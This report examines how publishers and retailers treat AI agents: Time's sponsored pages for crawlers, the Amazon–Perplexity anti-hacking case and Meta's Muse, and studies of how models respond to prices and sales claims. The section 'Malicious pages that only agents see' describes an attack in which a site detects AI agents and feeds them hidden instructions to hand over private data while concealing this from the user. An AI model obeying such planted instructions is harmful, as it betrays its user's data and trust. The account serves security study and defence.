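Testing an invented bot name as well would show how the site treats bots it doesn't recognize. If Time's servers had also sent the ordinary page to an invented name, Lane would have known that they treated Google-Extended like any unrecognized bot.

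Even a careful audit of this kind shows only how a site responds to a claimed name. Lane sent his requests from his own machine, not from OpenAI's or Anthropic's published network addresses. Time's servers accepted the names anyway, so anyone who claimed to be ClaudeBot could read the bots' version. The real ClaudeBot might still receive something else. Schmalbach's test and any others that simulate crawlers have the same limitation. An auditor could partly address this by asking the real assistant to open the page and copy its first lines.

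The evidence that the separate pages exist is better because Time has described them itself. Mark Howard, the magazine's chief operating officer, said in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* that Time sends agents to a markdown page with the sponsored facts. Only the list of which company's bots get which page depends on outsiders' tests.

### Who is allowed in

Time's published rules don't match what its servers do. Lane found that the site's llms.txt, a text file that some websites provide for AI systems, allows OpenAI, Perplexity, Scale and ElevenLabs and disallows everyone else, including Anthropic. But Time's servers sent the text version and the advertisements to every Anthropic bot that Lane imitated. The site's robots.txt file doesn't mention AI agents.

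Time's llms.txt file may be out of date. Time began to block AI bots by default in May 2026 and now admits about 70, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. That is far more than the file suggests, although one company can run several bots. The admitted bots include the crawlers of large AI companies and social platforms, and programs that keep Time's own website running.

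Reuters made the same change in the same month but states its choices in robots.txt, where anyone can read them. It allows ChatGPT's fetcher and some bots from Amazon, Google, Bing and Yahoo. Josh London, who runs Reuters's professional business, told Digiday that a bot must offer a fair exchange, which can mean paying for a licence, sending readers, helping the site function or bringing in advertising money. This rule names no company, but it strongly favours large AI companies, which can pay for a licence or send many readers, over small ones, which may be able to do neither.

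Blocking by default also shuts out bots that nobody has considered. When the publisher People Inc. replaced its list of banned bots with a list of approved ones, it went from blocking about 2,100 user-agent strings to more than 30,000. A new company's agent would be blocked until the publisher approved it, however well it behaved.

### Perplexity's objection

Perplexity, which has a licensing deal with Time, was the first AI company to object publicly to the ads Time serves to AI agents. In August 2026 it confirmed that it had stopped the ads from influencing its search index and agents, as Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports. It also warned that publishers who use such ads could lose standing in the index. Perplexity did not say what it counts as deceptive or how it removes the ads.

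Howard rejected the charge a month later in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). Time had met with Perplexity and shown it the text version beside the ordinary page's source code. Howard called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present information to a crawler. Time kept the advertisements, and Howard said Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down.

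Time's practice is a form of cloaking. Time labels the advertisement, so it does not deceive the bot about who paid. But the person who reads the chatbot's answer never sees the bot's page, so the label helps them only if the AI company passes it on. Removing the advertisement, as Perplexity does, avoids the problem.

Lane found that Time's servers sent the same version of the page to Perplexity's and OpenAI's bots. So if someone asks Perplexity and ChatGPT which bank to use, and only one answer draws on Ally's advertisement, the difference would come from how the two companies handle the page.

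Perplexity's refusal doesn't seem to have deterred advertisers. Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site The Information, said at the end of October that Time had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands and that several new advertisers were starting campaigns.

### From a bot's page to a chatbot's answer

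Lane's method can't show what happens to a page after a bot has fetched it. Seiden and colleagues studied that step by planting ten facts in each of their 20 test websites and varying those facts from scraper to scraper. They treated requests with the same user-agent string and network operator as coming from the same scraper. They gave the bots two months to collect the pages, then questioned the chatbots.

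A chatbot might produce a planted fact by chance, so the researchers required at least two facts that they had given to the same scraper. Each site had 592 different visitors on average, and each fact had at least 4,761 possible values. For a fact with 4,761 possible values, a random guess would match some visitor's value about one time in eight (592 / 4,761 ≈ 0.12). A second random guess would match that same visitor's value only about one time in 4,761.

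Several chatbots repeated facts that only a search engine's crawler had received. Where that crawler was Googlebot, the requests came from Google's own network, so they were presumably not from impostors. A chatbot that gets Time's articles through Google's index would see the ordinary page without an advertisement, even if Time sends the advertisement to the chatbot company's own bot. A site that sorts bots by company therefore has only partial control over which chatbot receives which version.

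Seiden and colleagues also found that chatbots can answer from copies of a page stored by the AI company or a search engine. Howard makes a similar claim about Time's advertisements, and argues that a view by an AI agent may be worth more than a view by a person because the agent keeps the information. His evidence is that, for some articles, Time sees more visitors arriving from AI services than citations by those services. This is weaker than the planted-text evidence, because Time would see the same pattern if it missed some citations.

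Planted text would also be a good way to test whether the advertisements work. Mobian currently asks AI search engines the questions in an advertisement and scores how often and how favourably the brand appears. But a correct answer about Ally could come from the bank's own website. If the advertisement contained a harmless detail that appeared nowhere else, such as a made-up product code, a chatbot that repeated it would almost certainly have got it from the advertisement, directly or through a stored copy. If no chatbot repeated it, the result would be less informative, because a chatbot can read a page without repeating every detail.

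### Malicious pages that only agents see

An attacker can use the same technique to hide harmful instructions from people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a website that uses fingerprinting to spot AI agents. It shows people a harmless page but gives agents one with text meant to divert them from the user's task, for example into handing over private data. The agent may then finish the original task as well, so that the user notices nothing.

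Shaked Zychlinski of the security company JFrog built a small test site of this kind and visited it with the programming tool Cursor, using one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attack succeeded with all three models, which newer ones have since replaced. The paper does not give the number of attempts. The test showed that the attack was possible in 2025 but did not show that anyone was using it.

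The test site treated all three models alike, so the experiment is about treating agents differently from people, not about treating different companies' agents differently. Like Lugoloobi and colleagues, Zychlinski warns of instructions tailored to one model, but he did not test any such instructions.

Zychlinski mainly advises developers to treat everything on a web page as untrusted, and to separate the part of an agent that reads pages from the part that plans its actions. He also suggests that agents vary their browser properties to blend in with human visitors, which would make them harder to attack but also harder for honest websites to recognise.

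Security companies have a similar problem when they check websites for malicious pages, because a site that recognizes their scanner can send it a harmless version. The scanner has to request the page posing as several kinds of visitor, including an AI agent, and compare the results, much as Lane did with Time.

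## Amazon's refusal of outside shopping agents

Amazon tries to keep outside shopping agents off its site altogether, whereas Time sends agents a different page. It sued Perplexity over one such agent in November 2025 and blocked another, Meta's Muse, in September 2026. The Perplexity case led to the first decision by a US federal appeals court on whether a provider breaks anti-hacking laws when its agent uses a site whose owner has refused it access.

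### From a warning to a lawsuit

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using its agents about a year before suing the company, and Perplexity agreed. Perplexity started again when it released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can look for products and buy them through the user's Amazon account.

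Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Because of its earlier refusal, Amazon would probably have blocked the Assistant immediately if the Assistant had identified itself.

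Amazon then tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Neither kept Comet out, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California.

Amazon's complaint, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, alleges that Perplexity deliberately set up Comet to pass off the agent's activity as a person shopping in Google Chrome, and that this puts customers at considerable risk. No court has ruled on the truth of either allegation after a trial. A Chrome user-agent string is weak evidence of deceit, because Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and browsers built on that code usually send one. Perplexity's refusal to add anything to the string, when it knew that Amazon required agents to identify themselves,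 is better evidence that it wanted the Assistant to go unnoticed.

Perplexity responded in a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation", arguing that Amazon should welcome the Assistant because "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (quoted in techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. It required Perplexity to stop the Assistant from using Amazon customers' accounts. Chesney thought the question was close but found Amazon would probably win, because it had not authorised the access and, in her view, it didn't matter whether the customers had. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out this reasoning.

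Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court put the injunction on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. On 4 August the court cancelled ("vacated") the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

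Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which dates from 1986. The law provides for criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. Cooley lists what Amazon had to show about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one, a term that covers Amazon's servers.
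5. The access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Chesney's decision rested on the second point, but the Ninth Circuit's rested on the first, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused.

The appeals court traced the path of the data to decide who accessed Amazon's computers. Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find waterproof boots on Amazon. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to that computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which respond with an instruction such as "click the search box". The browser carries out the click and sends Amazon the next request. Perplexity's servers choose each step but never exchange data directly with Amazon's servers.

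The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system. It first concluded that Perplexity itself had not done this, because all communication with Amazon came from the user's browser.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside customers' password-protected accounts. Judge Eric Tung had suggested something similar at the June hearing, as quoted in a news report on Stockopedia: "the user is giving the key to Perplexity, and Perplexity is then entering". He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. The court decided that the user enters, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

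The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as covering people and companies but not software, and it treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced it may be.

The court found support for this reading in the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The same definition of access applies in civil and criminal cases. Amazon's reading might therefore make Perplexity's customers criminals for using an AI browser, because they could be helping the company gain access illegally.

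Two earlier cases about Facebook had different outcomes. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable after its systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court found that BrandTotal had not accessed Facebook's computers when its browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Perplexity's Assistant does more than that extension, because it clicks and buys. But in both BrandTotal's case and Perplexity's, the company's own servers did not contact the website, and the Ninth Circuit treated this as decisive.

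Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the court held that liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the Ninth Circuit's ruling for taking the user's role seriously. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups had asked the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

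On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its main objection is that the ruling stops website owners from setting the terms of entry for AI agents, a decision Amazon thinks they are best placed to make. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes Amazon's warning about "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". This worry has some merit, because the court's test depends on which computer sends the request, and a careless agent can do as much damage in a customer's account from the customer's laptop as from a data centre.

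The Ninth Circuit turned Amazon down on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

In the August decision, the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two computer-access laws, based on the evidence so far. The judges wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The case continues in the lower court, although some news reports described the decision as a dismissal or a final win for Perplexity.

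The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service "for its users". Those terms bind the customers who accept them, so a breach claim would most naturally be against a customer who used an agent, not against Perplexity. Closing or restricting customers' accounts would be much easier than suing them, which would be unpopular and recover little from each.

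Amazon could also try to bring other claims against Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here servers), wrongful interference with a contract, and the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. The contract claim might suit Amazon's complaint best, because Perplexity offers customers a tool that they can't use on Amazon without breaking their agreement with the shop. The Ninth Circuit did not assess any of these claims.

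In an earlier dispute, LinkedIn, the professional networking site, could not use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from copying its public pages. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on it, according to Ropes & Gray. hiQ had used fake profiles, so its conduct differed from Perplexity's, but the case shows that a provider can defeat a CFAA claim and still lose for breaking a site's terms.

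Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's analysis, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users. If the users are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might bring a computer-access claim against them instead. That claim would probably be hard to win. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorisation by getting it for an improper purpose, and customers are allowed to see their own accounts.

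Goldman finds the policy question difficult. If every website can attach legal penalties to its terms, people may unknowingly break the law by visiting a site whose rules they haven't read. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and site owners need some way to keep out hostile visitors.

The court declined to ban the Assistant, but its ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit the Assistant or any other shopping agent. Amazon may keep trying to detect and block it. Later sections discuss whether competition and equal-treatment law limit that freedom.

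### The block on Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, while Amazon was waiting for the Ninth Circuit's decision. Muse is a personal agent for general tasks, including shopping, and people use it through an app much like a text conversation. People downloaded it more than 730,000 times in five days, and within two weeks it had passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

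Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September, ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse entirely. Meta declined (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon then saw a pop-up message describing Muse as an unauthorised agent whose continued access broke Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed" (The News International, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts*, 2026). This wording relies on Amazon's contract with its customers, which the Ninth Circuit had left untouched.

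Amazon gave several reasons for blocking Meta's Muse agent. Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use the shop, and Muse did not identify itself. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in their web requests. Muse could also open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asked it to. Amazon described this as an undisclosed third party moving through customers' accounts. Amazon also claimed that Muse captured customers' login details.

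Meta's public answer to the last point dates from the launch, when it said that Muse keeps passwords and card numbers in secure storage that the agent cannot read, and that a second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. The two companies' accounts could both be true, since a system can hide a password from the language model and still hold it on Meta's machines. TechSpot, however, sees a partial contradiction between them. Deutscher writes that Meta could in theory access the data in a customer's copy of Muse, and that Meta is testing a version that would make this impossible.

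These safeguards address what Muse might do with a customer's data. They would not help Amazon recognize when a visitor is Muse, a problem Meta could fix much more easily by adding an identifying line of text to Muse's requests. But Amazon had asked Meta to stay away altogether, so it might still block Muse even if Muse identified itself.

### Why the Comet ruling may not protect Muse

Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer, in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user gets one and can watch the browser at work. This changes the path that the Ninth Circuit traced:

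| | Comet's Assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the user's computer | In Meta's cloud |
| Whose machine contacts Amazon | The user's | Meta's |
| What the provider's machines receive | Screenshots | The pages themselves |
| Hacking claim after the August ruling | Unlikely to succeed | Undecided |

The court first asked whether the provider's own computers communicate with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's do not, but Meta's do. Cooley lists direct communication between servers and greater provider control over the agent among the facts that could lead to a different result.

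If Amazon sued Meta under the CFAA and showed that Meta had accessed its computers, the court would then have to decide whether that access was authorised, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided in August. Chesney's answer would favour Amazon, since Amazon had expressly refused permission. *Power Ventures* would also help Amazon, because the Ninth Circuit focused on authorisation in that case and held the company liable.

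Meta could still reasonably argue that Muse's virtual machine is like a rented computer that each customer controls, so the customer is the one who visits Amazon. Goldman mentions a copyright case that fits this argument, in which a company recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court decided that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that favours Amazon's side, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as Goldman understands the facts, relayed their requests through its own network addresses. Neither case decides how the CFAA applies to an agent in the cloud.

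OpenAI's cloud browser resembles Muse in this respect, while Claude in a customer's own Chrome resembles Comet. A website in the western states might therefore have a claim against OpenAI but not against Anthropic for the same purchase, even though the law does not single out either company.

Muse's design also makes it easier to block than Comet's Assistant. Amazon could recognise many cloud agents by their data-centre addresses before sending a page, but it would probably have to identify the Assistant by its behaviour.

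Wilson Sonsini advises companies that build agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites the agents use. Following this advice makes a provider safer from hacking claims, but it also makes the provider's agent harder for a website to tell apart from a person. This conflicts with the interests of companies like Amazon, which want agents to identify themselves.

### Security, service and advertising

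Amazon says it refuses outside shopping agents to protect customers. An agent inside an account can see addresses and past orders and can spend money, so a mistake or a malicious web page could do real harm. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping and customer service worse, arguing partly that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

On the evidence it had, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's claims about price and product choice weak and abstract, and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. But the court was deciding whether Amazon needed an immediate order against Comet, not whether Amazon's worries were sincere. Its view also doesn't apply to Muse, which raises a separate risk because the customer's login details are stored in Meta's cloud.

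Perplexity offered a different explanation in its appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has a lot of advertising revenue to protect. TechSpot puts it at $68 billion in 2025, about 10% of the company's revenue. Sellers pay for places among the search results because shoppers see them and sometimes click. An agent told to find size 39 boots for under €120 can skip these listings, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce* describes as among the high-margin parts of an online shop. If outside agents took over 5% of shopping on Amazon and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year. The loss could be much smaller, because some advertising appears outside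 the shop and some agents may respond to sponsored listings.

Agents also complicate billing for the advertising that remains. Amazon argues that it must filter out ads shown only to agents before it charges advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. This gives Amazon a legitimate reason to want agents to identify themselves, since declared agents are easy to leave out of the count. It also makes advertising part of Amazon's own case, not only a point its opponents raise.

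Amazon's own assistants work inside its shop. In May 2026, Amazon put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar, where the assistant answers some queries by default with comparisons and suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Customers who use it stay on Amazon's pages, while a customer who asks Muse may start from a conversation with Meta, which can then suggest a different shop.

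The size of the advertising business shows that Amazon has a commercial reason to refuse agents, but not that this is its actual reason. Amazon also refuses agents that identify themselves, which suggests that secrecy is not its only objection. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-requested fetcher, to the list of bots barred by its robots.txt file. ChatGPT-User gives its name in its requests, and Amazon used that name to refuse it. Amazon had also told Perplexity in advance that its products would not have permission, and asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse rather than just label Muse's visits.

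So an agent must identify itself to be admitted to Amazon, but doing so does not guarantee admission. This is consistent with Amazon's public statement, in which the company asks outside applications to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". With the second request, Amazon is demanding a veto, whatever its reason for wanting one.

The News International reports that since July 2026 Amazon's order emails have left out product names and pictures, for fear that rival AI systems would harvest them. This is another sign that Amazon cares about competitors' access to data as well as the safety of accounts. An agent that can read a customer's inbox could otherwise learn what the customer buys without visiting Amazon. The change protects Amazon's data, and perhaps customers' privacy, but it makes the emails less useful to every customer, including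 the many who have no agent.

The security and commercial explanations can both be true, and most of the evidence fits either. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has spoken of working with outside agents, according to techyes. Even if Amazon later admits some agents, that might not help distinguish the two explanations, because a contract with a provider could both set security standards and give Amazon a share of the revenue.

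### One policy for every provider, with uneven results

Amazon seems to refuse all shopping agents except its own, rather than singling out Perplexity and Meta. Modern Retail lists Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI among the companies whose bots Amazon's robots.txt restricts, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

Amazon took Perplexity to court but stopped Muse with a pop-up. The design of Perplexity's Comet browser could explain the difference, because technical blocks had failed against it. When Amazon dealt with Muse, it had a simpler remedy available and had just lost in court.

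A general refusal can still affect providers unequally, because Amazon can only block the agents it recognises. A provider whose agent states its name or runs from a known data centre is likely to lose access before one whose agent browses from a customer's laptop without identifying itself. Amazon's robots.txt rule against ChatGPT-User may also have little effect, since OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, no longer promises that its fetcher will obey robots.txt.

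### Retailers that let agents in

Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of many separate merchants, welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide along these lines, with companies like Amazon trying to keep shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest further purchases. Shopify has less reason to guard that attention because it earns money from merchants' subscriptions and from the payments they take, so a sale through Muse is worth about as much to it as a sale to a person visiting the shop.

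In July 2025 Shopify also added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files that ruled out "buy-for-me" agents and any other automated process that completes a payment without a final review step. The rule applied to agents from all providers, which could still fill a basket as long as they stopped before paying. Shopify's welcome for Muse does not show that it would treat a small, unknown provider's agent the same way.

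Walmart has taken a third approach and made agreements with particular providers. It announced in October 2025 that customers would be able to buy its products through ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it announced a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini. These agreements distinguish between providers more clearly than anything Amazon has done, since they give two named companies a way to sell Walmart's goods that others don't automatically get. They aren't evidence that Walmart blocks other providers' agents from its ordinary website, where a customer's browser agent might still be able to shop without an agreement.

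## Prices: what sellers could gain by knowing the buyer's model

As of early December 2026, no published audit or news report appears to document a seller charging buyers different prices depending on their agent's model or provider. No audit seems to have checked for such pricing and found none, either, so a seller could be doing it unnoticed. Studies of how shops steer human shoppers by device, covered in a later section, don't show whether sellers price differently for different agents. In simulated shops, however, models have reacted differently to the same prices and sales claims, and a seller could profit from those differences.

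### Discounts inside Google's AI search

Direct Offers, a Google advertising pilot, comes closest to a price that depends on the provider. Srinivasan (2026) announced it on 11 January in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping*. A retailer sets up a discount, such as 20% off, and Google's software controls when it appears to people using AI Mode, the company's AI search service. Early partners included Petco, Samsonite and some Shopify merchants. Google has also said travel companies such as Booking and Expedia will soon be able to make such offers.

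Someone who shops through Google's AI may therefore pay less for a rug than someone who uses ChatGPT. The retailer offers this discount through an advertisement it buys on Google's service, without working out which model the shopper is using. It may run similar discounts elsewhere.

In *Warren letter to Google on its AI shopping partnerships*, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that companies could "manipulate consumers into spending more and paying higher prices". Google rejected similar claims on X. It said that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that Direct Offers can only lower a price, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Prohibit Showing Different Prices In Search/AI Mode vs Website*.

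This rule protects Google's users from a surcharge but still allows price discrimination. For example, a shop that wants to charge most people €100 for boots and Google's users €80 can list the boots at €100 everywhere and offer Google's users a €20 discount.

An audit of whether prices differ by an agent's provider would need the same controls as an audit of page content, such as repeating identical requests. It should compare the price each agent sees for the same product, not what users of different agents end up spending.

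How much people spend can depend on which model they use, even when sellers treat everyone alike. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues gave 13 models the same list of 200 flights at fixed prices and the same request from 32 invented users, half of them wealthy. They did the same with health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. For flights, the average gap was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $177 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone comparing travellers' receipts could mistake this for discrimination by airlines.

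### How three models shopped

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what AI agents buy. The agent saw a screenshot of two rows of four products, taken from Amazon listings in categories such as fitness watches and toothpaste. It had to choose one for a typical person, with no instructions about taste or budget. The main results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

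The models often preferred different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time.

To find out why, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score *U* that rises with its rating and falls with its price. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by about 2.9. The badge would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 24% with Claude, and from 10% to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

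All three models bought less of a product when its price went up, but by different amounts. For a product with a small share of sales, the estimates imply that a 10% price rise would cut purchases by about 14% with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and by about 19% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A standard formula turns these estimates into prices. If each 1% increase in price cuts sales by *e*%, the most profitable price is the unit cost multiplied by *e* / (*e* − 1). For boots that cost the shop €40, this gives about €104 for Claude Sonnet 4 (*e* = 1.623), €105 for GPT-4.1 (1.612) and €74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.190). A modest difference between models could therefore lead to a large difference in price, although these prices are only illustrative because they go well beyond the price changes in the experiment and assume that competitors don't react.

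Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, if its product gained some other advantage:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | About double | About double | 17% more |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% more | 65% more | 138% more |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | About a third more | 67% more | About a quarter more |
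| Twice as many reviews | 19% more | 37% more | 17% more |

A platform such as Amazon controls product positions and badges, so it can exploit these differences in more ways than a seller can. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the two columns on the right. A platform that recognised the model could put its most profitable product where that model is most likely to choose it, without changing any prices.

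Models also differ in how they choose a seller. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had agents pick among Amazon sellers and found considerable differences in how much weight each model gave to price, ratings and delivery time.

### What a sales claim is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured in money how much one sentence in a listing can sway a model. The researchers showed each model two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one listing, and asked which pair it would recommend. They then raised the price of that pair in steps until the model recommended it only half the time. If the model reached that point when the pair was priced 10% higher, the sentence was worth 10% of the price. Models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers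 put each pair first equally often.

| Model | Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | Only a few left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
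| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

In the fourth column, the competing listing gave the same fact in negative form, that 1 out of 10 buyers returns the product. For $130 headphones, the experts' recommendation would be worth about $26 with GPT-4o and $2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers collected most of these results in July 2026, but newer models have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. TypeSafe AI's model Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, dates from September 2026.

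The percentages also depend on how strongly each model reacts to price, so a sentence with a low percentage may still have had an effect. At equal prices, every model in the table chose the product recommended by experts at least 75% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped choosing the recommended headphones once they cost slightly more.

When two identical products had no sales claims and one cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive one about 1% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 18% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35%, and Amazon's Nova Micro 44%, which is close to the 50% expected if it ignored price. OpenAI's and Anthropic's smaller models were thus less sensitive to price than their larger ones. This may be the most useful result for a seller that wants to charge by model. If free or cheap agents run on small models, their users could face higher prices.

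The ranking of the claims is more reliable than the exact percentages. Rewording the task changed some of GPT-4o's results by up to about eight percentage points, and each category had only six pairs of products. A real shopping agent would also have more than two options and could read reviews.

### Different words or a different price

Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting its listing for an AI buyer. They recorded what each model bought in 200 trials per category and picked one product at random from those that had sold. A second model received the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. It rewrote the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The researchers repeated the 200 trials with the new text.

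The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had large ones. One mouse pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and one phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller in each category changed its text, so the gains could be smaller if every seller did.

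Prices stayed the same in this test, so it shows the effect of tailored wording, not of price discrimination. A user who pays €100 for boots that others get for €80 has lost €20, and could prove it by comparing two receipts. If a tailored description sways the user's agent instead, the user pays the same price for those boots as everyone else, but they may be worse or more expensive than the boots the agent would otherwise have chosen. Tailored wording can also help the user, for example by mentioning that the boots are waterproof when the old description didn't.

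Sellers can also compete through wording alone. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI buyers choose among equally priced software tools, seeing only a random code name and a description for each.

A seller can often use persuasive wording without knowing the buyer's model. It could tell every visitor that over 10,000 customers have chosen its headphones, because that claim attracted all the models in the table. Knowing the model helps when a sentence attracts one model and puts off another. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them 19% of the time.

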